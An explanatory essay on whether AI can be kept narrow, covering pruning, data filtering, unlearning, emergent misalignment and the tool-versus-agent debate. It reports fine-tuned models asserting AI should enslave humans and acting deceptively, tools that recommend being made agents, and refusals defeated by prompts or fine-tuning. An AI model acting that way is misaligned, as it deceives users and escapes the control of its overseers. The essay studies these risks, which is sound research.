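Confining AI to limited tasks requires narrow systems that do those tasks well, but at present general systems often do them better. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) observe in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the most competent system in any particular field is now a general one. The best models for programming can also answer questions about Roman history, home cooking and medical diagnosis. Even a product for a single field is usually a fine-tuned general model.

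Some capable systems are narrow, such as AlphaFold, Stockfish and Waymo's cars. Their tasks have a clear measure of success and plenty of examples to learn from, and they require little knowledge of anything else. Writing payroll software requires broader knowledge, because the programmer has to understand the client's request, the tax rules and what could go wrong on payday.

General models lead partly because a company can sell one model for many purposes, and perhaps also because some narrow skills are hard to learn without broader training. Michaud and colleagues tested the second explanation, and also whether a developer could train a general model and then cut it down to a narrow one.

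### Learning a hard task through easier ones

In their test, a neural network is given a string of 0s and 1s and must determine whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd or even, a property called parity. It has to learn which positions count from examples with the correct answers. A few extra digits indicate which parity puzzle it should solve.

Suppose the string is 1 0 1 1 0 0.

| Puzzle | Positions that count | Digits in those positions | Number of 1s | Answer |
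|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4 and 6 | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | Even |
| B | 2, 3 and 5 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | Odd |
| A and B combined | All six | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | Odd |

A network that can already solve A and B has a shortcut to the combined puzzle, because the combined answer is odd exactly when one of the two separate answers is odd and the other is even.

In the main experiment, the string had 64 digits. Each of the four simple puzzles used four different digits, and the combined puzzle used all 16 of those digits. When Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on all five puzzles in equal amounts, 27 learned the combined puzzle within two billion examples, typically needing fewer than 200 million. None of the 40 networks they trained on the combined puzzle alone learned it.

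The combined puzzle is so hard to learn by itself because a partial solution does no better than guessing. A network that has found 15 of the 16 positions still gets only half its answers right, since the missing digit is as likely to change the answer as not. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose the four in a simple puzzle. Once a network has learned the simple puzzles, it only needs to combine their four answers, and a second internal layer gives it somewhere to do that. The results fit this explanation. Of the networks trained on all five puzzles, those with two internal layers learned the combined one much faster than those with a single layer, and somewhat more often (27 of 40 compared with 19).

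Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know whether real tasks show similarly strong effects. In most real tasks, partial learning is enough to get some answers right. A program that has learned only part of what a tumour looks like will find some tumours, so it can improve step by step. The extra training that helped was also closely related to the target task, since the simple puzzles were parts of the combined one. The experiment therefore supports teaching a medical model anatomy as well as scans more than it supports teaching it an unrelated subject such as Roman history.

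### Cutting a general model down

If each skill had its own neurons, the small units that make up a network, a developer could easily remove unwanted skills from a general model by deleting the neurons for those skills. This is called pruning. To test how well it works, Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two separate combined puzzles and tried to keep one while removing the other. They measured how much removing each neuron changed the error on the wanted puzzle, deleted the least important neurons first, and then retrained the network briefly.

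The networks often kept some of their skill at the unwanted puzzle, because the two skills were spread across many of the same neurons. How entangled the skills were varied a great deal between networks, even when only the random starting point differed.

More training before the pruning helped. Michaud and colleagues trained the network to minimise

error on the wanted puzzle + λ × Σ √(sum of the squares of a neuron's weights)

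where the weights are the strengths of a neuron's connections, Σ adds up the result for every neuron, and λ sets how much this penalty matters. A neuron that contributes little to the wanted puzzle costs more than it is worth, so training pushes all its weights towards zero together. After this treatment, the researchers could delete more neurons, and they could no longer recover the unwanted puzzle. Clean removal is therefore possible, at least in a very small network.

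They then compared pruning with training a small specialist network from scratch and with distillation, in which a small network learns to copy a large one, including the probability the large one gives to each possible answer. The first task was to recognise handwritten even digits with 97% accuracy. Pruning needed fewer examples for a network of a given size, and it produced the smallest networks that reached this accuracy. The other methods could not consistently reach it with fewer than 25 internal neurons.

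The second job was to predict text in files of Python code. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama 3.2 1B, a small general language model, and compared it with new networks that they trained from scratch or distilled from a larger Llama model. Pruning again needed much less data, but the pruned model started with everything Llama had already learned, and the comparison doesn't count that earlier training. So pruning is the most efficient of these methods for someone who already has a general model, but someone still has to build that model.

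The Python experiment also gives two reasons for doubt. After some retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least important for Python. If Python had its own neurons, the choice of neurons should have mattered. Michaud and colleagues also didn't test what else the pruned model could do, so they didn't show that their smaller Python model was narrower.

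They see a deeper uncertainty behind these results. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, developers should in principle be able to transfer a few of them to a small model without losing quality. If its ability comes from a single method of reasoning, it may be hard to make a narrow system as strong as a general one.

### Are neurons more separate than researchers thought?

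*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a paper from October 2026, gives some support to the idea of separate parts. In it, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers were largely mistaken in their long-held belief that most neurons respond to several unrelated things. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative signals separately. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these signals had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

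Anthropic published similar findings in November. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the model's output. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already found that describing a model's workings takes about as few neurons as it does artificial "features", which researchers usually extract with a second network.

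But a neuron that does only one thing can still be used in many tasks. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds the word "John", both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Deleting that neuron to make the model worse at hacking could also make it worse at answering questions about the Bible. They also found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons.

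A model may also need few neurons for any one word but a great many over a whole task, because the neurons that matter for one word may not matter for the next. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes a test that kept only the most active neurons for each word or piece of a word. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that about 92% of the neurons in the tested parts of the model could be switched off with only a 2.9% rise in the model's error. When inneratom-ai repeated the test on 23 models, the larger ones needed more neurons for each word, though these made up a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many as the smallest.

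These findings should help a developer see what a cut would damage and check whether the cut worked. They don't show that a developer can separate one skill from the rest, which the pruning experiments suggest is the harder problem.

### Leaving knowledge out of training

Instead of removing an ability from a model, a developer can avoid teaching it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology that might be relevant to weapons. They listed suspicious terms and searched the training text for documents containing two or more of them. Their strictest filter discarded all of these documents, about 8% of those in the main stage of training. A gentler version used a small classifier to keep some harmless ones in the final stage. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

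The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered model on questions about the dangerous material, but about as well on other subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million words and word pieces of relevant text. This largely failed, whereas fine-tuning had defeated earlier safeguards within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not very many for a determined attacker, but they think good data would be hard to get. The text they used and its test questions were part of a set that cost more than $200,000 to make.

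In this case the model really does lack the knowledge, but someone can supply it again. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could answer correctly. An agent that can search the web might therefore find what its developer left out, though the person using it could presumably find the same page, so the model may add little. The experiments also used fairly small models and multiple-choice questions about harmless substitutes for dangerous knowledge.

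Filtering can be quite precise. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from a model while keeping biology. They hid individual words and word pieces from training, so that a long article with one medical paragraph would lose only that paragraph. Their largest filtered model was as poor at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing power. Discarding whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training with about one 30th of the computing power. The filtered models scored little better than chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

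The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging. But the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and leading models are far bigger. Rathi and Radford also found that filtered models could still learn to refuse medical questions, which eases the worry that a model has to understand a dangerous subject to avoid it.

O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering training data works as well for tendencies, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests, as it does for precise facts. Precise facts come from a small share of documents, but a model can pick up a tendency from almost any part of the training data. They tested models that another team had trained on text with harmful material filtered out, and those models did not consistently resist attacks better than models trained on unfiltered text.

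All these experiments produced general models with a gap. A narrow system would need nearly everything removed except one subject. Filtering that heavily might cause the problem seen in the parity experiment, where the network never learned the hard task because it hadn't seen the easier ones.

### Knowledge that is only hidden

Unlearning is meant to remove an ability from a model after training. A developer typically trains the model further to do badly on the forbidden subject while staying good at everything else. The method may then appear to have worked, because the model's score on four-choice questions about the subject falls to about 25%, no better than guessing.

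A model that scores low on a test may still have the knowledge being tested. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined publicly available models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and concluded that most of the unlearning methods seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. According to the Chinese outlet 新智元 (*Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*, 2026), the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the full text of each answer instead of asking it to choose a letter. 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

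Hidden knowledge can return when a model is fine-tuned on harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues tested a method called circuit breaking, which trains a model so that dangerous subjects scramble its internal activity. It performed about as well as filtering at first, but quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A company that fine-tuned such a model on its own documents might remove the safeguard without meaning to.

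Circuit breaking had one advantage over filtering, which was that it kept a model from using a dangerous passage that someone gave it. The two methods worked better together than either did alone. But no combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

Better unlearning may be possible. *Erase or Hide?*, a 2026 conference paper, finds that common methods create neurons that suppress the right answer but leave the knowledge in place. It proposes a training method that discourages such neurons, and reports that this reliably erased the target knowledge and held up better when researchers retrained the model. It would be useful to know whether the method also passes Shone and Dunlap's test.

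Most products use simpler restrictions. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, instruct it to discuss only chest scans, or filter its inputs and outputs. All of these leave the ability in place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work, describes safety fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Rathi and Radford point out that people can get past trained refusals with carefully worded prompts or further fine-tuning, and that low-effort prompts have also defeated filters. If anyone can download a model, users can leave out the instructions and the filter.

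Hiding an ability may still be enough for some purposes. The hospital that uses a chatbot only to sort letters could add a short program that discards any output except the five category names. Someone might still write a letter that gets sorted into the wrong category, but they couldn't use it to obtain malicious software from the model. This restriction is strong because the hospital lists what it allows and doesn't have to foresee everything it should forbid. It wouldn't work for a model that has to write free text, and it wouldn't help if someone stole the model.

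O'Brien and colleagues suggest a compromise for companies that keep their models on their own servers. The company could leave dangerous knowledge out of the model and store it in a separate database, which the model could consult only in trusted users' sessions. As with Fable and Mythos, one model would then have a wider scope for some users than for others. But someone who tricked the public version into ignoring its instructions could not get the dangerous knowledge, because the model would not contain it.

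### When narrow training has broad effects

Fine-tuning is the usual way to turn a general model into a specialist, but it can also change how the model behaves far outside that speciality. *Emergent Misalignment*, a February 2025 paper by Betley, Tan and colleagues, describes language models that were fine-tuned to write code with security flaws without telling the user about them. In conversations unrelated to programming, the models then asserted that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively.

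The effect was strongest in GPT-4o. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) later described the work in *Nature*. Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある* (2026) summarises the main numbers.

| | Original GPT-4o | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Writes insecure code | Rarely | More than 80% of the time |
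| Gives misaligned answers to selected unrelated questions | 0% | About 20% |

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the broad change did not appear in the controls, where researchers fine-tuned models on secure code or on insecure code presented as educational. So narrow training alone is not enough to cause the change. The problem seems to depend on examples that show an assistant quietly doing something harmful. A company that fine-tunes a model on good radiology reports has no particular reason to expect it, but a company whose data contain a lot of reckless advice might have one.

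Two papers agree that narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly, but they disagree about whether the effect is a stable change inside the model or partly reflects superficial features of the data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, and notes that even a very small adjustment to a model's weights can produce it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment through narrow fine-tuning but found it much more brittle. At first, a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could push models into misalignment and back repeatedly.

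One explanation is that fine-tuning brings out a character the model has already learned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity that exists before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random pattern of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the original pattern to a model that had not been fine-tuned made that model misaligned too. This is good evidence that the pattern causes the behaviour in the models tested, and it suggests developers might prevent the problem without giving up fine-tuning.

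Simpler changes to training may not be enough. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried several training schedules but found no convincing example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. They also found that the damage was uneven, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning helped predict which questions it would later answer badly. Developers might use this to decide which questions to test first.

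If the persona explanation is right, the risk depends on how the narrow system was made. A general model fine-tuned to label chest scans may have learned many personas that the fine-tuning could bring out, while a network trained only to label chest scans has none. The supplier of the fine-tuned model should therefore test it on subjects unrelated to chest scans.

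## What is given up by staying narrow, and would the limits hold?

A supplier can fine-tune a general model to read chest scans, and the resulting product draws on what the general model has already learned. A rule against building general models would remove that option. How much we lose by staying narrow therefore depends on how much of AI's value comes from general systems. People might also give up that value without becoming safer, if rivals ignored the limits or users gradually abandoned them.

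### What tool AI could still deliver

Aguirre expects the loss to be small, and claims in *Keep The Future Human* that tool AI can deliver almost everything people want from AI. He argues that people have barely begun to use the systems they already have, and that some of the most capable ones are narrow, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions. Physics doesn't need an artificial nuclear physicist, because human ones already exist and could do more with better tools. Developers could also combine several components, including ordinary software, into a system people can understand. That system could be highly general and capable even if no single part came close to AGI.

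This claim also covers some general systems, because Aguirre's tool AI includes general models that only answer questions and general models that are no more capable than people. A rule of one task per system would ban chatbots, while Aguirre's rule would allow them and ban highly capable general agents that work alone for days.

AlphaFold is good evidence that even the stricter rule would still allow a lot of useful AI. Google DeepMind has used it to predict the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, while working out the shape of just one in a laboratory can take months or years. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

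In 2026, however, general models settled several conjectures that had resisted mathematicians for decades, and Anthropic's latest model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. General models made the largest advances in mathematics even though the subject looks ideal for a narrow system, since a computer can check a proof. Aguirre's remark about nuclear physicists also looks weaker now, because the number of physicists is limited and a company can run a thousand copies of a model that does part of their work.

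Aguirre's rule might have allowed some of these results, since a mathematician could still ask a general model a question and have a computer check the answer. But Anthropic's model worked for 30 hours on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and having a person approve every step would have slowed it enormously.

Medicine would probably lose less at first from staying narrow. A general model may propose a hundred promising drugs in a day, but it can't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for two years. The loss would grow if general systems learned to predict which drugs would fail, because researchers could then skip many of the trials.

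### Who pays for waiting

Aguirre accepts that curing diseases would take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". He thinks the delay is worth accepting because almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits if people wait until they can build AGI safely, whereas they may not get a second chance if they rush and lose control.

This argument depends on how much waiting would reduce the risk from AI and how many deaths narrow systems could prevent in the meantime, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that unrestricted AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths and narrow systems would prevent none. Waiting ten years for unrestricted AI would then mean 60 million more deaths. If the wait also reduced the chance that AI kills all eight billion people by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average. With these invented numbers,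 waiting is better if it reduces that chance by more than 0.75 percentage points. If narrow systems could prevent half of the deaths that unrestricted AI would, a reduction of about 0.4 points would be enough.

People who disagree about waiting often disagree about how much it would reduce the risk of extinction. Someone who puts the whole risk at one in 10,000 will think waiting sacrifices millions of people for almost no reduction in risk, while someone who puts it at one in ten, and thinks a decade of research could halve it, will consider the wait well worth it. Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting, since extinction would prevent them from existing.

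The calculation also doesn't show who would be harmed by waiting. Humanity can later reverse a decision to wait, but that won't help a patient who has died in the meantime. The people with most to lose have diseases that nobody can yet treat, or live far from any doctor and might have relied on a general assistant. On the other hand, Aguirre expects AI agents to replace far fewer workers outright if nobody builds AGI, though he still thinks large job losses are probable.

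Waiting has its own risks. A pandemic or a war might do damage that more advanced AI could have prevented. Rivals might also use the time to build the same systems with less care, and people would then face the dangers of those systems as well as the harm from the delay.

### A superintelligence for each field

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, wants to avoid much of this loss by building systems that far exceed people in particular fields. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) describes AI that tends towards "the domain specific" and has real restrictions on its autonomy. He thinks such systems would be easier to contain and align than a single unlimited one. He also says nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how people could control a system that keeps improving itself.

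Suleyman's three example fields vary greatly in breadth. Two are medicine and clean energy. The third is an AI companion for everyone, which would help people learn, act, be productive and feel supported. A system that can tutor a child in any subject and share an adult's daily mental load would need most of the abilities of a general assistant. "Domain-specific" is therefore a weak limit unless the size of a domain is also limited.

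Medicine is his best example. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. The system works through a case step by step, asking for information and ordering tests. According to 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, several simulated doctors each propose a diagnosis, then debate and check one another's answers. The system also weighs what each test might reveal against its cost.

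| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 22% without references, 36% with them |
| Emergency admissions in the United States | 80% | 47% |

MAI-DxO was right on the hard cases nearly four times as often as the doctors when they couldn't use textbooks or internet searches, and a little more than twice as often when they could. The second comparison is fairer because doctors can look things up at work. The doctors were also generalists, and 박 reports that the technology site TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams normally handle such difficult cases.

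The study used simulated consultations, so it "did not establish patient outcomes" (EconoTimes, *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*, 2026). A correct diagnosis helps only if it leads to better treatment. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to study the system with real patients.

MAI-DxO is a narrow product built on general models. The version Microsoft announced in June 2025 combined several of them, including OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Microsoft takes step toward ‘medical superintelligence’*. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reported that the system solved up to 85% of the hard cases, about the same as in the published study. *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases* (Yesil, 2026) comments that arranging models into a panel improves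 accuracy, but that the underlying models still account for most of it.

So far, Suleyman's proposal does not offer a way to do without general AI. Microsoft limits MAI-DxO through how it arranges the models and what it lets them do, but the models themselves can still write software or legal letters. A rule against building general models would have prevented this medical system too, while a rule limiting only how companies use such models could have allowed it.

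### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Even if narrow or closely supervised AI delivered most of the benefits, people might not be content with it for long. Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a version of this problem in 2012. Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI. The institute wanted to work out how to give a superintelligent agent goals that were good for humanity.

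In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) called this plan extremely dangerous. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the design. He preferred a tool to an agent. By his definition, both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data, but a tool explains the result to the user, while an agent takes that action.

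Karnofsky expected AGI to work as a tool by default, because nearly all software already did. Some people objected that an AI would need to act to gather data. He replied that a tool could treat its data as fixed and recommend collecting more. Others objected that programmers would build agents anyway, to gain power over their rivals. He replied that such programmers would also ignore advice about safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents.

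Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that most of the difficulty lies in the step "explain the result". A chess program can recommend a pawn move, but its full reason is a search through billions of positions. If a superintelligent tool recommended a DNA sequence that would supposedly cure cancer, no one could verify the claim by reading the sequence. Developers could train the tool to give explanations that people understand and like, but that would reward it for influencing them. For example, a tool that scored its answers by how happy they made the user might recommend taking drugs.

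He also disputed that software is usually a tool. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mixture without waiting for a person's approval. People overlook the many programs that act alone because the ones they notice are those that consult them.

Karnofsky's prediction held for a while, since the chatbots of 2023 mostly produced text and left people to act on it. Developers then connected the same models to browsers and other programs, and by late 2026 the leading companies sold agents that could work for days. Karnofsky was right that calculating an action and carrying it out are separate steps, but that separation made it easy to add the second step later. Yudkowsky's worry about explanations has held up well too, since a fluent police summary can hide its omissions.

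### Why agents displace tools

The writer Gwern Branwen made the case that tools would lose to agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Part of it is economic. People don't want excellent directions to a destination, Branwen observes, but to arrive without having to drive. A person who must approve each step also limits how fast the whole job can go. Let h be the share of the time that the person takes and s be how many times faster the AI becomes. Then

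overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Suppose a person and an AI system each account for half the time a job takes. If the AI becomes ten times faster, the whole job goes only 1.8 times faster, and the person accounts for 91% of the time. However fast the AI becomes, the job can never go more than twice as fast as it did originally. An employer therefore gains more by removing the person as the AI improves.

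That gain might be worth giving up if the person caught mistakes, but the person may stop being useful. Branwen describes chess tournaments where people played with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. From around 2007, as the programs improved, players increasingly won because their human opponent had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

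Branwen also argues that agents learn better than tools. An agent can choose which examples to study, run its own experiments and spend longer on hard problems. AlphaGo reached professional strength by predicting human moves, and became superhuman only after it played against itself. An agent can also do anything a tool can by only giving advice, so Branwen concludes that the best agent must be at least as capable as the best tool. This conclusion depends on the agent having learned when not to act. It also doesn't show that the agent is as safe as the tool, because the agent's extra options include harmful ones.

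A tool might even recommend that it be made an agent. *Tools want to become agents* describes asking an AI for the best plan that uses only its owner's resources. Those resources include the AI, so the best plan may well be one that the AI carries out itself.

The spread of agents by late 2026 fits Branwen's prediction. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the same explanation, that companies build agents because their users want them. But most of that growth happened where no law prevented it, so it is good evidence of what an open market produces but weaker evidence that a legal limit would fail. For example, Waymo left California's freeways when the state told it to, despite strong commercial reasons to stay.

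Branwen's argument is also about autonomy, not breadth. AlphaGo is an agent, but it only plays Go. If Branwen is right, people who want to keep AI under close direction will face constant pressure to relax their rules, while people who want only narrow agents, such as driverless taxis, could meet much of the market's demand for autonomy.

Some researchers think that tools will remain important because they do a different job from agents. Most of a language model's ability comes from learning to predict a fixed collection of text, and developers add the agent's behaviour afterwards. On this view, agents are built on top of tools, so they don't make tools obsolete. But users could easily turn such a tool into an agent, as they could with Bengio's Scientist AI.

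### Drexler's network of services

Drexler (2019) thought that people would have little reason to build a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argued that people value AI for particular services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single service needs every ability. People would also need a way to develop new services, but that could be a service too. Together, these services could eventually do everything a general agent could, a prospect he called comprehensive AI services.

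He used medical research to show how this might work. An agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or experiment on people against their will. But a research programme consists of many separate jobs, such as modelling cells, running experiments and deciding which projects to fund. A different system could do each job, while regulators and ethics committees supervised the parts that affect patients. Engineers could test each component separately and have competing systems check one another's proposals.

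Drexler also addressed the pressure for speed. He accepted that machines would take over fast decisions, such as when to launch a defensive missile. But he argued that people could keep control of strategy, because a system good enough to make excellent decisions could instead offer them a list of excellent options. Governments take years to plan a nuclear strategy even though it may call for a response within minutes.

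Ngo (2019) argued in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. He also argued that many jobs don't divide neatly. To write his critique, for example, he had to keep his overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, and he couldn't see how separate services for reading, understanding and writing would share it. Something would also have to coordinate the services, and a coordinator with a broad understanding of the world and long-term plans would look much like the agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

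Ngo also expected people to disappear from the process. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or on the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The company might then connect the two systems and tell them to maximise its share price. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it a more relevant threat than most.

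Ngo also thought merging services that need similar abilities would probably be more efficient, because a single system that learned new tasks quickly wouldn't need retraining for each one. The cost of training did become a major obstacle to narrow services. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, points out that training a new model for every task is wasteful when one general model can be adapted to all of them. It compares two imaginary economies. In one, automating each task costs $1 trillion. In the other, a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion.

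| Tasks automated | A separate model for each task | One general model, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| 10 | $10 trillion | $1.009 trillion |
| 100 | $100 trillion | $1.099 trillion |

This is an economic pressure towards breadth, just as the delay caused by human approval is a pressure towards autonomy. The pressure is limited because specialised models are cheaper to run. A company that translates millions of pages a day may prefer a small translation model, though it will probably make that model by shrinking a general one. Many products made from the same general model would also share hidden faults.

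By late 2026, Drexler's record was mixed. In *Import AI 441* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits him with foreseeing that powerful AI would first arrive as a collection of services rather than as one inscrutable agent. But a reader replying to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* argues that ChatGPT was already more unified than Drexler's work suggested. Both have a point. When Fable 5.2 built an operating system with more than 1,000 sub-agents, it divided a large job into small ones, much as Drexler proposed. But the sub-agents were not independent systems that different teams had trained for different tasks, so they provided much less of the mutual checking he wanted.

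Drexler's claim that general agents offer "no compelling value" has held up less well, since customers now pay for them. But he never thought they were impossible. He wrote in 2019 that there was no clear line between safe services and dangerous agents, and that someone would probably build a dangerous one unless others actively prevented it. In a 2023 follow-up, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, he added that dangerous agents might emerge fairly easily and perhaps unavoidably. He hoped that people would already have powerful services to defend themselves with.

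Drexler's prediction that leaders would keep strategic decisions for themselves is still largely untested. No government or large company has openly handed its overall strategy to an AI system. But a leader who always picks the first option an AI system lists has kept only formal control, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this from real control.

### Competitors and rival states

A developer can limit only its own systems. Suleyman calls this a collective action problem, because companies that accept fewer restrictions may develop superintelligence faster. The leading closed models are only months ahead of the best models that anyone can download, so if one company stopped at its present level, its customers could move to something comparable fairly soon.

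Falling costs make the problem worse. Suppose a system costs $1 billion to build, and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds every year. After five years, matching it would cost about $4 million, which a small company could afford. A limit that only a few rich developers need to accept today might then need the cooperation of thousands. But the most advanced systems at that point would still cost far more, so a rule covering only those systems would still affect only a few companies.

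Military competition is another pressure, because a government that fears a faster enemy may accept less human control than it otherwise would. According to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the US Air Force has found it very hard to recruit and keep enough pilots to oversee its drones, and there are signs that these pilots are starting to approve the drones' decisions without scrutiny.

Aguirre thinks that a race to AGI makes no sense even for the winner, because a race between the United States and China would only decide which country loses control to superintelligence first. He proposes that the US government instead launch something like the Apollo programme to build secure and controllable AI. The programme would develop security mechanisms on computer chips, methods for proving that a system has a working off switch, software that resists attack, and AI for scientific research.

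Whether governments would agree depends on what they think would happen to the winner. The table gives one country's payoffs in two invented cases. Higher numbers are better.

| What the country believes | Its choice | Rival keeps the limit | Rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner can control AGI | Keep the limit | 3 | 0 |
| | Break it | 4 | 1 |
| Nobody can control AGI | Keep the limit | 3 | −10 |
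| | Break it | −10 | −10 |

If the winner can control AGI, each country does better by breaking the limit, whatever its rival does, so both break it and each gets 1 instead of 3. If nobody can control AGI, a country that expects its rival to keep the limit is better off keeping it too. Evidence that control would fail could therefore help preserve a limit as much as a promise to respect it would. But the limit would still fail if even one government remained confident that its engineers could control AGI.

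This also exposes a gap in Drexler's argument. Even if general agents offered no better services than his network, they might still attract someone who hoped to seize power before others could prepare. He replied that defenders with advanced AI services could have far greater resources for intelligence and planning than any newcomer. That is plausible if the defenders start well ahead, but much less so if the newcomer is a great power.

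### Technologies that people have held back

Supporters of limits reply that competition doesn't always win. Governments and scientists have restrained several technologies that promised military power, profit or knowledge.

| Technology | How far restraint has worked | How AI differs |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Nine states have them; President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 might by the 1970s | Bombs need rare materials and conspicuous factories, while anyone can copy a finished model |
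| Biological weapons | Most states have joined the 1972 treaty that bans them, but the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge programme after signing | Germ weapons have almost no commercial use |
| Human cloning | Many countries banned it after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned child | Few people want to clone themselves, while huge numbers already use general AI |
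| Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer | Countries have stopped making nearly all of them since the Montreal Protocol of 1987 | Industry found good substitutes, while narrow AI often performs worse than general AI |

These cases show that restraint is possible, but most involved technologies that seemed less valuable than general AI. Countries gave up germ weapons and cloning partly because they expected to gain little from them. General AI already earns its owners money, and the same model may write a company's software and help an army plan an attack.

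The nuclear comparison is closer than it first seems. A finished model is easy to copy, but training one of the most advanced still takes a vast number of specialised chips in large buildings that use a great deal of power. The ozone treaty also gives Aguirre some support, because tool AI is meant to be a substitute. If it met nearly all of people's needs, as he expects, companies would have less reason to resist a ban on the rest. That support weakens as general agents improve relative to tools.

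The closest precedent for what Aguirre wants is a pause in genetics research. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February, agreed on precautions, and then resumed most of the work. The voluntary pause lasted because the field was small and researchers could hope to make the experiments safe within months. AI developers have investors to satisfy, and nobody knows how long it would take to make AGI safe.

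One person also broke a limit in genetics. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite a broad scientific consensus against doing so. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and other scientists did not rush to copy him. The limit survived because one violation affected a few children and didn't give anyone else the means to repeat it. If a developer broke a limit on AI and published the model, anyone could use it the same day.

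The number of developers matters a great deal when a single violation would defeat the limit. If each developer has the same independent chance of breaking the limit in any year, adding developers raises the chance that at least one will break it.

| Developers | Yearly chance that each breaks the limit | Chance that the limit lasts ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 74% |
| 3 | 5% | 21% |
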